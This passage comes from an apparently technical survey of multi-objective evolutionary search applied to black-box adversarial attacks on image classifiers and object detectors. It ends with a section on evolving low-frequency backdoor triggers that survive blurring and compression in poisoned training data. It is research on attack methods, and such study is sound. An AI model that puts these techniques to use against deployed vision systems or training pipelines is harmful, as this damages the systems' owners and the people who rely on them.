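$$\text{B}: \frac{0.60-0.10}{0.85}+\frac{1.20-0.35}{1.15}\approx 1.33, \qquad \text{D}: \frac{0.95-0.25}{0.85}+\frac{0.70-0.05}{1.15}\approx 1.39 .$$

The algorithm keeps A and F because they are the ends, and it narrowly keeps D and drops B. Without the division by the ranges, B and D would tie at exactly 1.35, and the algorithm would choose between them at random.

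The result is also awkward for an attacker. F gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 and D gives it 0.60, so no other class can have more than 0.40, and neither attack has fooled the network. B, with 0.25, may well have done so. NSGA-II has discarded a probable success and kept two certain failures, because it selects for spread along the front and the attacker has expressed no preference for one part of it. (The failures aren't useless, since their small perturbations may combine well with A's in the next generation. NSGA-II also picks the parents by tournament, drawing two candidates at random and taking the one with the better rank or, at equal rank, the larger crowding distance.)

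The original algorithm calculates all the distances once, then removes as many candidates as necessary. If two near-identical attacks sit in an otherwise empty stretch of the front, each can make the other look redundant, and the algorithm may remove both. A later variant removes one candidate at a time and updates its neighbours' distances after each removal. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (Zheng and Doerr, 2022) cites a proof that this variant approximates the front better on OneMinMax with two objectives.

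### What a weighted sum can't reach

An attacker could instead combine the objectives into a weighted sum and repeat the search with different weights to get different trade-offs. This works on some Pareto fronts, but on others it misses attacks that no other attack dominates.

Take three attacks with scores (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0) on two objectives to be minimised. None dominates another. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, their weighted sums are $1-w$, 0.6 and $w$. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always 0.5 or less, so one of the two extreme attacks always beats the middle one, and more runs with different weights won't change that. A middle attack at (0.4, 0.4) would win for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. A weighted sum can select a middle attack that lies below the straight line between the two extremes, but not one that lies above it. Weighted sums therefore miss the middle of a front that bulges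 away from the origin (a non-convex front).

The six-attack front doesn't have this problem, since a weighted sum can select A, B, D or F. But it selects D only if the weight on the loss is between about 0.46 and 0.50. Just below that range it selects F, and just above it selects B. On a nearly straight front, a tiny change in the weights can move the result a long way, which may partly explain why Liu and colleagues' triggers changed so abruptly as they raised $\alpha$.

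The Tchebycheff form replaces the sum with a maximum. Suzuki and colleagues write it as

$$g(x\mid\lambda,z^*)=\max_i\ \lambda_i\,\lvert f_i(x)-z_i^*\rvert ,$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1 and $z^*$ is the ideal point, made up of the best value of each objective taken separately. A candidate's score is its worst weighted shortfall from that ideal. For the three attacks, the ideal point is (0, 0). With equal weights, the extremes both score 0.5 and the middle attack scores 0.3, so the middle one wins.

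The example generalizes to any Pareto-optimal attack that falls short of the ideal on every objective. If each weight is inversely proportional to the attack's shortfall on that objective, all its weighted shortfalls are equal. A rival with a lower maximum weighted shortfall would have to be closer to the ideal on every objective. It would then dominate the attack, which is impossible because the attack is Pareto-optimal.

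The maximum can also give the same score to two attacks when one dominates the other. With equal weights of 0.5, (0.6, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both score 0.3, although the second dominates the first. Dutta and Kaya (2011), in *A New Scalarization and Numerical Method for Constructing Weak Pareto Front*, use a Tchebycheff-type form to approximate non-convex fronts. The weak Pareto front in their title contains every point that no other point beats on all objectives at once, so it can include a point like (0.6, 0.6), which (0.6, 0.4) ties on one objective and beats on the other.

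### Many weightings in one run

Running a separate search for every set of weights would waste queries, because attacks that suit similar weights tend to resemble each other. MOEA/D (multi-objective evolutionary algorithm based on decomposition) runs all the searches together. Zhang and Li (2007), in *MOEA/D*, split the problem into many single-objective subproblems, each with its own weights, and solve each one using information from its neighbours. Suzuki and colleagues adapted it to adversarial images as follows:

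1. Spread a set of weight vectors over the possible trade-offs and give each its own current candidate. The neighbours of a subproblem are the 10 with the closest weights.
2. Set the ideal point to the best value found so far on each objective.
3. For a chosen subproblem, make a child from its own candidate and two others, using the differential-evolution step and then a mutation. With probability 0.8 the two others come from the neighbours, and otherwise from the whole population.
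4. Query the victim with the child, and update the ideal point if the child improves on it.
5. Go through the subproblems in that same group in random order, and let the child replace the first candidate it equals or beats under that subproblem's own weights.

To see how this differs from NSGA-II, give three subproblems the weights (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8) for loss and norm. The ideal point of the six attacks is (0.10, 0.05). If each subproblem could take its best candidate from all six, the scores would be:

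| Weights (loss, norm) | A | B | C | D | E | F | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.68 | B |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.575 | 0.325 | 0.425 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.425 | D |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.17 | F |

This time the search keeps B and discards A. If the first weights were (0.9, 0.1) instead, A would score better than B, with 0.115 against 0.135. The attacker still has to choose weights, but a poor choice now leaves a gap in the results instead of ruining the whole search.

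Unlike the crowding distance, the Tchebycheff form above doesn't divide each objective by its range, so its results also depend on the scale of each objective. If the attacker measured brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every norm would be 255 times larger and F would be the best solution to all three subproblems. The objectives therefore need rescaling first.

Step 5 can also include a hard requirement, such as keeping the correct class's probability below a threshold. A child that meets the requirement replaces a candidate that doesn't, whatever their Tchebycheff scores. Attacks like F would then lose their place once a working attack was available to replace them.

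### Measuring a whole front

Comparing two searches means comparing two sets of points. The most common measure is the hypervolume, the size of the region that a set weakly dominates, cut off at a point $r$ that is bad on every objective. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define it for a set of points $S$ as

$$H(S)=\Lambda\big(\{\,q : p\le q\le r \text{ for some } p\in S\,\}\big),$$

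where $\Lambda$ is area for two objectives and volume for three, and $p\le q$ means no worse on every objective. (Most papers call $r$ the reference point, but it marks a poor outcome, and has nothing to do with the reference point that an attacker would like to reach.)

Take the front A, B, D, F with $r=(1, 1.3)$. The region splits into vertical strips, one for each attack. A strip runs from the loss of its attack to the next loss along, or to 1 for the last, and its height is 1.3 minus the norm:

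$$0.15\times0.10+0.35\times0.60+0.35\times0.95+0.05\times1.25=0.62 .$$

Removing B would reduce the hypervolume by 0.175, removing D by 0.1225, and removing A or F by only 0.015. By this measure, NSGA-II discarded the most valuable of the four attacks, B, leaving A, D and F with a hypervolume of 0.445. The three MOEA/D winners, B, D and F, have 0.605. The SMS-EMOA algorithm uses hypervolume instead of crowding distance to choose survivors, so it would have removed A or F.

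But these figures depend on $r$. With $r=(2, 2.3)$, removing A would reduce the hypervolume by 0.165 and removing F would reduce it by 0.315, while the figures for B and D would stay the same, so D would become the least valuable. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns of this sensitivity and gives a common rule, which places $r$ a tenth of the front's range beyond the worst value on each objective. For the six attacks, that gives $r=(1.035, 1.315)$. If $r$ is too close to the front, any attack that lies beyond it on even one objective adds nothing to the hypervolume.

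Hypervolume remains popular because a set of attacks that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (2013) calls it the only common measure with this property. However, a larger hypervolume doesn't imply dominance. The set B, D, F has a much larger hypervolume than A, D, F, yet nothing in it dominates A, and an attacker who needs the lowest possible loss should prefer A, D, F. Calculating hypervolume exactly also takes a lot of computation when there are many objectives, so several algorithms estimate it by random sampling.

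### When almost nothing dominates anything

Suppose the attacker adds a third objective, the number of changed pixels, and B changes 400, C 250, D 300 and E 120. B no longer dominates C or E, and D no longer dominates E. All six attacks are now on the first front. Adding an objective can easily remove dominance between two candidates, but can create it only if their previous scores were identical.

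Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, work out how fast this happens. If the objectives are independent and ties are negligible, one random candidate beats another on all $m$ objectives with probability $1/2^m$. Either of the two could be the winner, so the chance that one dominates the other is $1/2^{m-1}$. They also measured the share of non-dominated candidates in random populations of ten, on artificial problems with bit strings:

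| Objectives | Chance that one of two candidates dominates the other | Non-dominated share of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | about 30% |
| 3 | 1/4 | about 50% |
| 4 | 1/8 | over 70% |
| 6 | 1/32 | over 90% |

Domination is even less likely when the objectives conflict, as success and invisibility do, so these figures probably overstate its chance for attacks. Once nearly every candidate is on the first front, ranks no longer distinguish better candidates from worse ones, and NSGA-II chooses survivors by crowding distance alone.

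Crowding distance is unreliable with three or more objectives. Zheng and Doerr give an example with five candidates and four objectives, all to be maximised. Two candidates are nearly identical, with scores of (99, 101, 0, 200) and (101, 99, 0, 200). Another two, (0, 200, 99, 101) and (0, 200, 101, 99), are also nearly identical. The fifth scores 100 on every objective, which makes it a balanced compromise, far from all the others. Yet its crowding distance is only 0.08, whereas every other candidate gets at least 0.98 from a single objective. The algorithm sorts by each objective separately, and in each sorted list the compromise falls between the 99 and 101 of one pair, although both members of that pair are far away on the other objectives. NSGA-II would therefore discard the compromise first. This can't happen with two objectives, because sorting a non-dominated set by one objective puts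 it in reverse order of the other, so each candidate has the same neighbours in both lists.

Zheng and Doerr also prove that NSGA-II keeps missing a fixed share of the front on versions of OneMinMax with three or more objectives, even if the population is several times larger than the front. The number of generations for which this lasts grows exponentially with the size of the front. With 400 bits and four objectives, the front has 40,401 points, but at most 1,608 candidates can have a crowding distance above zero. NSGA-II chooses among the rest at random.

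That proof relies on objectives with few distinct values. Pixel counts can tie, but a network's scores rarely do, so the result doesn't carry over directly to attacks. The five-candidate example needs no ties, so it could also occur with continuous scores. *A Crowding Distance That Provably Solves the Difficulties of the NSGA-II* (2024) changes only the algorithm's crowding distance and proves that the new version finds the whole front efficiently on four standard test problems with many objectives. Wang and colleagues instead reduced the number of objectives in their attack from three to two. They started with the probability of the correct class and the $l_0$ and $l_2$ norms, then dropped the $l_0$ norm because a perturbation that changes few pixels often has an acceptable $l_2$ norm too.

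## How are competing goals searched together for adversarial images?

In work presented at a 2019 conference, Suzuki and colleagues tried three sets of objectives on adversarial images, using MOEA/D each time (their method would also accept NSGA-II). The first set is the obvious one: the probability of the correct class and the size of the perturbation. In the second set, success is a condition, and the search trades off two measures of the change:

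$$\min \|\delta\|_0,\qquad \min \|\delta\|_1 \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad P(\text{correct class}) < 0.2 .$$

The $l_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Without the condition there would be nothing to trade off, because the unaltered image scores zero on both norms and dominates every other candidate. (The condition doesn't quite guarantee success. With ten classes, a correct class at 0.19 still wins if the other nine share the rest evenly.)

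### From a few strong changes to many faint ones

The test image for this second set was a 32 × 32 photograph of a frog, and the search used one variable for each of its 3,072 colour values. Suzuki and colleagues wanted attacks that change more pixels than the one-pixel attack but fewer than gradient attacks, which usually change every pixel. After 1,000 generations with a population of 500, the front held attacks that changed from 15 to over 400 pixels. The network labelled the clean image "frog" with 99.28% confidence, but it labelled all three of the attacks they show from the front "deer", with 41.8% to 50.3% confidence.

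The starting population may explain some of that range. Suzuki and colleagues divided it into eight groups, from one that changed up to 0.5% of the pixels by up to 200 brightness levels to one that changed up to 95% of them by up to 16. If the percentages refer to colour values, 0.5% of 3,072 is about 15, which is also the count at the sparse end of the final front, so the search may never have got below the count it started with. The procedure makes roughly 100 new candidates per generation, so this one small picture took something like 100,000 queries.

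The third set of objectives is for an attacker who can't control the angle at which the image reaches the network. The search minimises the size of the perturbation, along with the average and standard deviation of the correct class's probability over rotations of up to 60 degrees either way. A low average alone can hide an angle at which the attack fails. Suppose one attack leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.05 at eight angles and 0.95 at a ninth, while another leaves it with 0.16 at all nine. The first attack has the lower average, 0.15 against 0.16, so a search that minimised only the average would choose it. But its standard deviation is higher, 0.28 against 0, so neither attack dominates the other when the search uses both objectives.

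The standard deviation has a loophole, since an attack that fails equally at every angle also scores zero. Suzuki and colleagues closed it by requiring an average below 50%, and a probability below 10% for the unrotated image. The attack they picked from the resulting front kept "frog" at 5.9% or less at all nine angles they list. On the clean image it had been above 70% at seven of them. (At the other two, the network already took the clean frog for a cat.)

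Giving each colour value its own variable would take 150,528 variables for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Suzuki and colleagues tried two shorter encodings. The direct encoding changes only brightness, in blocks of 3 × 3 pixels, and takes 5,625 variables. The second encoding uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites a block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Each candidate contains one or more recipes for changing the strengths of those waves, plus one number per block that selects which recipe to apply, if any. The reported sizes are consistent with 784 blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and 64 numbers per recipe, which gives 848 variables for one recipe and 1,424 for ten.

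Both encodings fooled the network VGG16 on a photograph of a tabby cat, and the version with ten recipes left the least conspicuous marks. Suzuki and colleagues counted similar labels as correct, so changing "tabby" to "tiger cat" didn't count as fooling the network. They then used the DCT encoding on five more photographs, and VGG16 classified an airliner as an aircraft carrier with 94.9% confidence. The seven images across the four experiments are enough to show that the method can work but too few to estimate a success rate.

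### Where to change the image, and by how much

In 2021, Wang and colleagues attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs with LMOA, which searches on two objectives: the correct class's probability and the $l_2$ norm. They had originally included a third objective, the pixel count, but dropped it. They also shrank the search.

The first is an attention map. Wang and colleagues run the photograph through their own copy of SqueezeNet and compute a heat map of the regions that contribute most to the predicted class. LMOA may change pixels only where this map is above zero. Computing the map requires no queries to the victim, but the map helps only if the victim relies on the same regions as SqueezeNet. Wang and colleagues tried other networks in place of SqueezeNet and found that the choice made little difference.

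The second is to record separately where to change the image and by how much. Each candidate has a list of bits and a list of real numbers, and the perturbation is their product, entry by entry:

$$\delta_i = b_i \, r_i , \qquad b_i \in \{0,1\} .$$

Multiplying the bits (1, 0, 0, 1) by the amounts (12, −30, 5, −8) gives the perturbation (12, 0, 0, −8). Flipping one bit can remove a change, whereas a search on the amounts alone would have to hit exactly zero. The search keeps each amount even while its bit is 0, so the −30 returns if the second bit flips back to 1. This lets the search undo a bad deletion, which SparseEvo cannot do.

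Even so, the lists can be very long. LMOA uses the MOEA/PSL algorithm, which follows much the same loop as NSGA-II but, during the search, trains two small neural networks on the non-dominated candidates to compress the lists and expand them again. For some of the children, the algorithm compresses both parents, applies crossover and mutation to the short versions, and expands the results. The idea is that good attacks on one image have a lot in common, so a few numbers can describe their differences.

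Wang and colleagues ran a population of 50 for 200 generations, or 10,000 queries per image, and chose the successful attack with the smallest $l_1$ norm from the final Pareto front. Accuracy fell to 0% on both ResNet-101 and Inception-v3, from 77.1% and 78.4% respectively. ZOO, an older attack that estimates gradients, used more than 220,000 queries and left accuracy at 10% on ResNet-101 and 12% on Inception-v3.

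I'm less confident in the claim that LMOA also makes smaller changes. Its average $l_2$ norm on ResNet-101 was 3.96, against 4.82 for ZOO, but the same table gives 0.036 for the label-only Boundary Attack. With brightness between 0 and 1, a norm of 0.036 could change only about 84 of the 150,528 entries by a single brightness level. That would hardly fool a network, so the norms are probably on different scales.

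Wang and colleagues also tested Suzuki and colleagues' method on 30 images. ResNet-101 still classified 2 of them correctly and Inception-v3 classified 5 correctly, while neither model classified any correctly under LMOA. Suzuki and colleagues' method seems to have had the same 10,000 queries as LMOA, perhaps a tenth of what Suzuki and colleagues used on a much smaller image.

They credit the result partly to MOEA/PSL, because NSGA-II produced larger perturbations on two test images. But *PICA* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021), an attack from an overlapping team, did well with plain NSGA-II. It used the same two objectives and the same kind of attention map, but kept only every second pixel inside it, in a checkerboard pattern. Neighbouring pixels tend to carry similar information, so this halves the number of variables while losing little information. On 100 ImageNet photographs, with 10,000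 queries each, accuracy fell from 85% to 0% on ResNet-101 and from 83% to 2% on Inception-v3. The two attacks can't be ranked because they used different image sets, but a good encoding seems to have made the specialised algorithm unnecessary for fooling the network.

### Photo filters instead of a norm

These attacks all need a new search for every image and use a norm as a proxy for how visible the changes are. In 2021, Baia and colleagues instead searched for a single sequence of photo filters that would fool the network on most images, with no limit on how much a pixel could change.

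A candidate is an ordered list of Instagram-style filters with two settings each. One is the intensity of the effect, and the other is a strength $s$ that blends the filtered image with the original:

$$x' = (1-s)\,x + s\cdot\text{filter}(x) .$$

Each of the five filters can be used at most once. A list of all five has 120 possible orders and ten settings, so the search space is much smaller than that of a photograph's 150,528 colour values. An outer genetic algorithm chooses the filters and their order, using NSGA-II for selection, and an inner search tunes the settings of each new list.

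Instead of a norm, the search minimises the share of images on which the attack fails and the share that a detector flags. The detector, Feature Squeezing, classifies each image again after coarsening its colours and smoothing it, and flags the image if the two predictions differ too much. Smoothing tends to remove fine noise, so the prediction reverts to what it was before the attack. A filter shifts colours evenly across the whole picture, and this change presumably survives the smoothing.

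Neither objective measures whether a person would notice the change. Baia and colleagues looked at filtered images beforehand and chose a range for each setting that kept the results natural-looking. The attack is called unrestricted because no norm bounds it, but these hand-picked ranges still limit how much an image can change. The search does not favour gentler filters within those ranges, and they suggest adding an image-quality score as a third objective in future work.

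They tuned the filters on 200 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on the other 9,800 images of the test set, with three versions of the inner search:

| Inner search | ASR, 200 tuning images | ASR, 9,800 new images | Successes flagged, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | 70% | 63.7% | 3.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | 68.5% | 63.8% | 3.4% |
| Random change, better one kept | 61% | 56.3% | 4.5% |

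With the genetic algorithm, about 6,250 of the new images changed label and the detector flagged about 210 of them, so about 62% of all the images were both successful and unflagged. Baia and colleagues compare the low detection rates with the 84.5% that Feature Squeezing had achieved against eleven earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. Those attacks weren't tuned against it, though, and this one was. (The ASR here also counts any change of label, so an image that the network first got wrong and then got right is a success.)

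A universal attack requires one large search, but the result can then be applied to each new image without searching again. By a rough count from the reported settings, the search required about 90,000 image classifications, excluding the extra predictions that the detector needs, which is enough for nine LMOA searches. But the attack fails on more than a third of the images.

Baia (2023) later developed the filter idea into the One-for-Many attack, which can also sharpen edges and add light gradients. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) includes a universal attack with the more common goals of attack strength and low visibility.

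### Two goals for an object detector

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class, instead of one label for the whole image. A box is a true positive if it has the right class and the area it shares with the real object is more than half of their combined area. Otherwise it is a false positive.

The natural attack is to remove the true positives, but it often disappoints. Detectors tend to produce several candidate boxes around one object. If the attack changes the label of the best box around a bicycle, a slightly worse box that still says "bicycle" can take its place, and the detector has lost almost nothing. Liang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection*, therefore added a second goal, which is to have more false positives. Their argument is that wrong boxes block new correct ones from appearing.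 For a group of boxes, write

$$f = \sum_{\text{boxes}} \Big(\max_{l\ne c} s_l - s_c\Big),$$

where $s_c$ is the score of the box's current class and $s_l$ the score of any other class $l$. The attack, called GARSDC, minimises

$$-0.5\, f_{\text{true}} + 0.5\, f_{\text{false}} .$$

The first term pushes the true positives toward a different class. The second is meant to preserve the false positives' wrong labels. The objective is a weighted sum with fixed weights, and each search returns one attack rather than a Pareto front, although Liang and colleagues describe the method as a search for Pareto-optimal solutions.

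The second goal, causing false positives, also helps lower the detector's mean average precision (mAP), the score used to measure the attack. mAP ranges from 0 to 1 and drops when the detector misses objects or confidently reports false ones. Adding the false-positive goal to PRFA, an earlier black-box attack, lowered the mAP of the detector GFL from 0.31 to 0.27 and that of YOLOX from 0.31 to 0.28.

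A perturbation has more than two million variables here, because the images are large. GARSDC makes the search manageable as follows:

1. Build two perturbations with gradients, one on each of two surrogate detectors with different architectures. These two are the entire starting population.
2. Pick a random patch of the image, starting at 0.05 times the image size and halving at set points as the queries add up. Discard it if it has no connection with any predicted box.
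3. Divide the patch into four parts and run crossover and mutation within each part. Score a part mainly by the boxes it overlaps.
4. Merge the best results from the parts, keep the best overall, and return to step 2.

(Liang and colleagues also give a guarantee on the quality of the solution, but it assumes that adding more entries never makes the result worse, and perturbations don't have to behave like that.)

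They attacked six detectors on photographs from the MS-COCO collection, with an $l_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and at most 4,000 queries per image:

| Detector | mAP, clean | mAP, PRFA | mAP, GARSDC | Queries, PRFA | Queries, GARSDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATSS | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 3,500 | 1,837 |
| FCOS | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3,395 | 3,106 |
| GFL | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 3,570 | 1,838 |
| CenterNet | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 3,697 | 2,817 |
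| YOLOX | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 3,220 | 2,691 |
| DetectoRS | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 3,925 | 2,938 |

On average, GARSDC lowered mAP by a further 0.12 and saved about 1,000 queries. (The abstract has "about 1000 times", which would be a very different claim.)

Much of this gain comes from the surrogates, so GARSDC is best thought of as a transferred gradient attack that an evolutionary search then improves. When Liang and colleagues gave PRFA a starting perturbation from a surrogate, its mAP on GFL dropped from 0.31 to 0.21, more than twice the effect of the second goal. A genetic algorithm on the whole image, with the same kind of start, reached 0.25. Using random patches lowered that to 0.20, dividing the patches lowered it to 0.18, and adding the second surrogate lowered it to 0.16. The second surrogate also cut the queries from 3,037 to 1,838. On YOLOX, dividing the patches made the attack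 slightly worse, raising mAP from 0.29 to 0.31.

Doan, Yüksel and Cheng (2022), in *Butterfly Effect Attack*, ran a full NSGA-II search against detectors. They wanted faint changes in one part of a street scene to disturb detections in another, so they used three objectives: a small $l_2$ norm, damage to the detections, and distance between the perturbation and the objects. In one example, noise on the left side of the image made YOLOv5 miss bicycles on the right. They trained 25 copies each of YOLOv5 and the transformer-based DETR and tested 16 images on every copy, with a population of 101 over 100 generations. They concluded that the transformers were easier to disturb from a distance, possibly because attention connects any two regions of the image.

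For each original box, Liang and colleagues' damage objective measures how well the new boxes of the same class still overlap it. Adding a new box where there is no object doesn't change this measure, so the search isn't rewarded for the false positives they were trying to produce.

### Which goals really conflict?

| Attack | Searches for | Limit on the change | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and colleagues | One image | None beyond the search ranges | Two or three, depending on the version |
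| Wang and colleagues, LMOA | One image | Region of the attention map | Correct-class probability, $l_2$ |
| Wang and colleagues, PICA | One image | Half the pixels in that region | Correct-class probability, $l_2$ |
| Baia and colleagues | Many images | Hand-set filter ranges | Failure rate, detection rate |
| Liang and colleagues | One image | $l_\infty$ of 0.05 | True and false positives, summed |
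| Doan and colleagues | One image | None beyond valid colours | $l_2$, damage, distance |

Making an attack succeed clearly conflicts with keeping the change to the image small. Liang and colleagues set a fixed limit on the size of the change rather than minimizing it, and their two remaining objectives may conflict little. A true positive that changes class becomes a false positive, so one successful step serves both objectives. The fixed weights are therefore less of a problem than they would be for balancing success against size.

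Whether the norms conflict depends on which ones the attacker picks. In a toy classifier that responds linearly to two pixels, each level of change in pixel A lowers the correct class's score by 3 units, and each level in pixel B lowers it by 2. The attack must lower the score by 300 units in total.

| Change | Pixels changed | $l_1$ | $l_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A by 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| A by 69, B by 46 (rounded) | 2 | 115 | 83 |

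Changing A alone is best on both the pixel count and $l_1$, so those two don't conflict here. The $l_2$ norm, however, is lower when the change is spread over more pixels. Wang and colleagues dropped the pixel count from LMOA's goals on the grounds that it is often compatible with $l_2$. Both do fall as an attack gets weaker, but among attacks of equal strength, minimising $l_2$ spreads the change over more pixels. Without the pixel count as a goal, only the encoding and the attention map keep LMOA's changes sparse. Real networks aren't linear, so the $l_1$ norm and the pixel count can conflict too. Suzuki and colleagues' front suggests that they do, although an unfinished search could also leave such a spread. Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, kept both the number of changed pixels and the size of the changes as goals.

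The average and the standard deviation over rotations conflict mainly for mediocre attacks. A probability can't go below zero, so if its average $\mu$ is close to zero, its standard deviation must also be small, at most $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. For the frog attack, the average over the nine listed angles is about 2.4%, so the standard deviation can be at most 15 percentage points, and it is actually 1.6.

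In Baia and colleagues' results, the two inner searches with the higher success rates also had the lower detection rates, on both the tuning images and the new ones. The researchers had expected a trade-off between raising success and lowering detection. Three pairs of numbers are too few to rule one out, and it could still appear at higher success rates.

In Doan and colleagues' search, the distance objective conflicts with the $l_2$ norm because of how it is calculated. It multiplies each pixel's distance from the objects by the strength of its change, so making every change twice as strong doubles both the distance score and the $l_2$ norm without moving anything. Some solutions on the resulting front would therefore differ in how strong the changes are, but not in where they are. Dividing the distance score by the total strength of the changes, which gives an average distance, would avoid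 this.

When objectives are correlated, an attacker can often drop some. *MOS-Attack* (2025) starts with eight loss functions as objectives, each rewarding misclassification in a slightly different way. An analysis of which losses work well together then led to a strong version with only three. Its smooth formulation suits gradient methods better than evolution. Using fewer objectives can also save time. *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* (2024) compared five search variants on five image classifiers, and the single-objective variant was faster than the four multi-objective or many-objective ones.

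*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes the recent method most similar to these attacks, a gradient-free search on two objectives. In each round it sorts 50 candidates into fronts and uses the best 15 to update CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that maintains a probability distribution over candidates and shifts it toward the better ones. It orders candidates randomly within each front to explore different kinds of attack. As a result, nearly unaltered images that fool no model lose the priority that NSGA-II gives them for being at the end of a front.

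## How are backdoor triggers evolved for poisoned training data?

Testing a trigger takes more compute than testing a perturbation. A trigger has no special effect on a network trained only on clean images, so each candidate requires a training run instead of a query. The score is also noisy, because training on the same images in a different order gives a slightly different loss.

A backdoor trigger creates a weakness in the network, rather than exploiting an existing one as an adversarial perturbation does. Almost any consistent pattern works as a trigger if it is strong enough, and the visible BadNets patch succeeds almost every time without any search. Search is used for the harder task of finding a pattern that people overlook but a network still learns, and that survives blurring or compression.

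### Writing a trigger in frequencies

Both attacks in this section that poison training data place the trigger in an image's frequencies instead of its pixels. They use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), the rewriting into wave patterns that Suzuki and colleagues also used. For one colour channel with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the strength of each wave is

$$X(u,v)=\sum_{i,\,j} a_u(i)\,b_v(j)\,x(i,j), \qquad a_u(i)=N_u\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi u}{H}\big(i+\tfrac12\big)\Big).$$

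Here $x(i,j)$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, both counted from 0, and the sum covers every pixel. The wave goes through $u$ half-cycles down the image and $v$ half-cycles across it. Its height varies with the row as $a_u(i)$ and with the column as $b_v(j)$, which follows the same formula with $v$, $j$ and $W$ in place of $u$, $i$ and $H$. $N_u$ is $\sqrt{1/H}$ for $u=0$ and $\sqrt{2/H}$ otherwise. Each pair $(u,v)$ is a frequency band. The zero-frequency band $(0,0)$ holds the overall brightness, and bands farther from it hold finer waves.

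A single row of four pixels is enough to show why the choice of band matters. Take brightness values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which the transform turns into four strengths. Then blur the row by replacing each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's (at the ends, the pixel itself stands in for the missing neighbour):

| Half-cycles across the row | Strength in the clean row | Share that remains after blurring |
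|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 1 | −0.446 | 85% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.032 | 15% |

Suppose the attacker adds 0.2 to one of these strengths. In the band with one half-cycle, this changes the pixels by about (0.13, 0.05, −0.05, −0.13). In the band with three, it changes them by about (0.05, −0.13, 0.13, −0.05). The two triggers have the same $l_0$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ norms, so limiting any of these norms would not favour either trigger. But blurring reduces the added 0.2 to 0.17 in the band with one half-cycle and to 0.03 in the band with three.

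JPEG compression has a similar effect for a different reason. It rounds each strength to a multiple of some step, and it generally uses larger steps for finer waves, where people are less likely to notice the error. With a step of 0.1 for the coarse band, the clean strength rounds to −0.4 and the altered one to −0.2, so the trigger survives in full. With a step of 0.5 for the fine band, −0.032 and 0.168 both round to zero and the trigger is gone. (Real JPEG applies the transform to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, whereas these attacks apply it to the whole image, so the match is only approximate.)

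The transform also preserves the $l_2$ norm, so an attacker who minimises the change in pixels also minimises it in frequencies. Both triggers measure 0.2 in both pixels and frequencies.

### One sum to minimise

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, searched for such triggers with a single objective. Their attack, LFBA, changes three frequency bands, which it picks from the 18.3% of the spectrum nearest the zero-frequency corner. A cap limits the change in each band (0.5 for CIFAR-10). The search minimises

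$$\sum_{\text{poisoned images}} \text{loss} \;+\; \|\text{change to the image}\|_2 ,$$

where the loss comes from a surrogate that has trained briefly on the poisoned images.

The formula has no coefficient to balance attack success against the trigger's norm, so the trade-off depends on whether the code sums or averages the loss over the poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 5%, 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would be poisoned. If their average loss is 0.01, the summed loss is 25, while a typical LFBA trigger has a norm of about 0.3, so the search would optimize almost entirely for attack success. If the code averages the loss instead, the loss term is 0.01 and the norm dominates.

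Qiao and colleagues describe the search method as simulated annealing, which they count as an evolutionary algorithm. In its usual form, simulated annealing keeps one candidate, alters it slightly in each round, and sometimes accepts a worse version, though less and less often as a "temperature" falls. Their pseudocode does something simpler. Each round draws new bands and new magnitudes at random, without reference to the best trigger so far, and the temperature only determines when to stop. That is random search with a memory of the best result. (The printed comparison even keeps the trigger with the *higher* objective, which must be a slip, as the text says that the better one survives.)

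Even so, the attack's success rate was above 99% on all five datasets, and benign accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 93.14% to 92.91%. If the code follows the pseudocode, good low-frequency triggers can't be very rare.

Limiting the trigger's frequencies mattered far more than the search method. With the limit, Qiao and colleagues' trigger had an average attack success rate of 94.06% on poisoned CIFAR-10 test images put through eight kinds of filtering and compression. When they let the same search use the whole spectrum, the resulting trigger worked 99.73% of the time on unprocessed images but only 9.04% of the time, on average, after processing.

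When fewer images were poisoned, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was still above 86% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, but it dropped to around 20% at 0.1%. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, it was still around 80% at 0.1%. In the conference version of the paper, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) also tested vision transformers and report that the attack works on them.

### Three objectives instead of a sum

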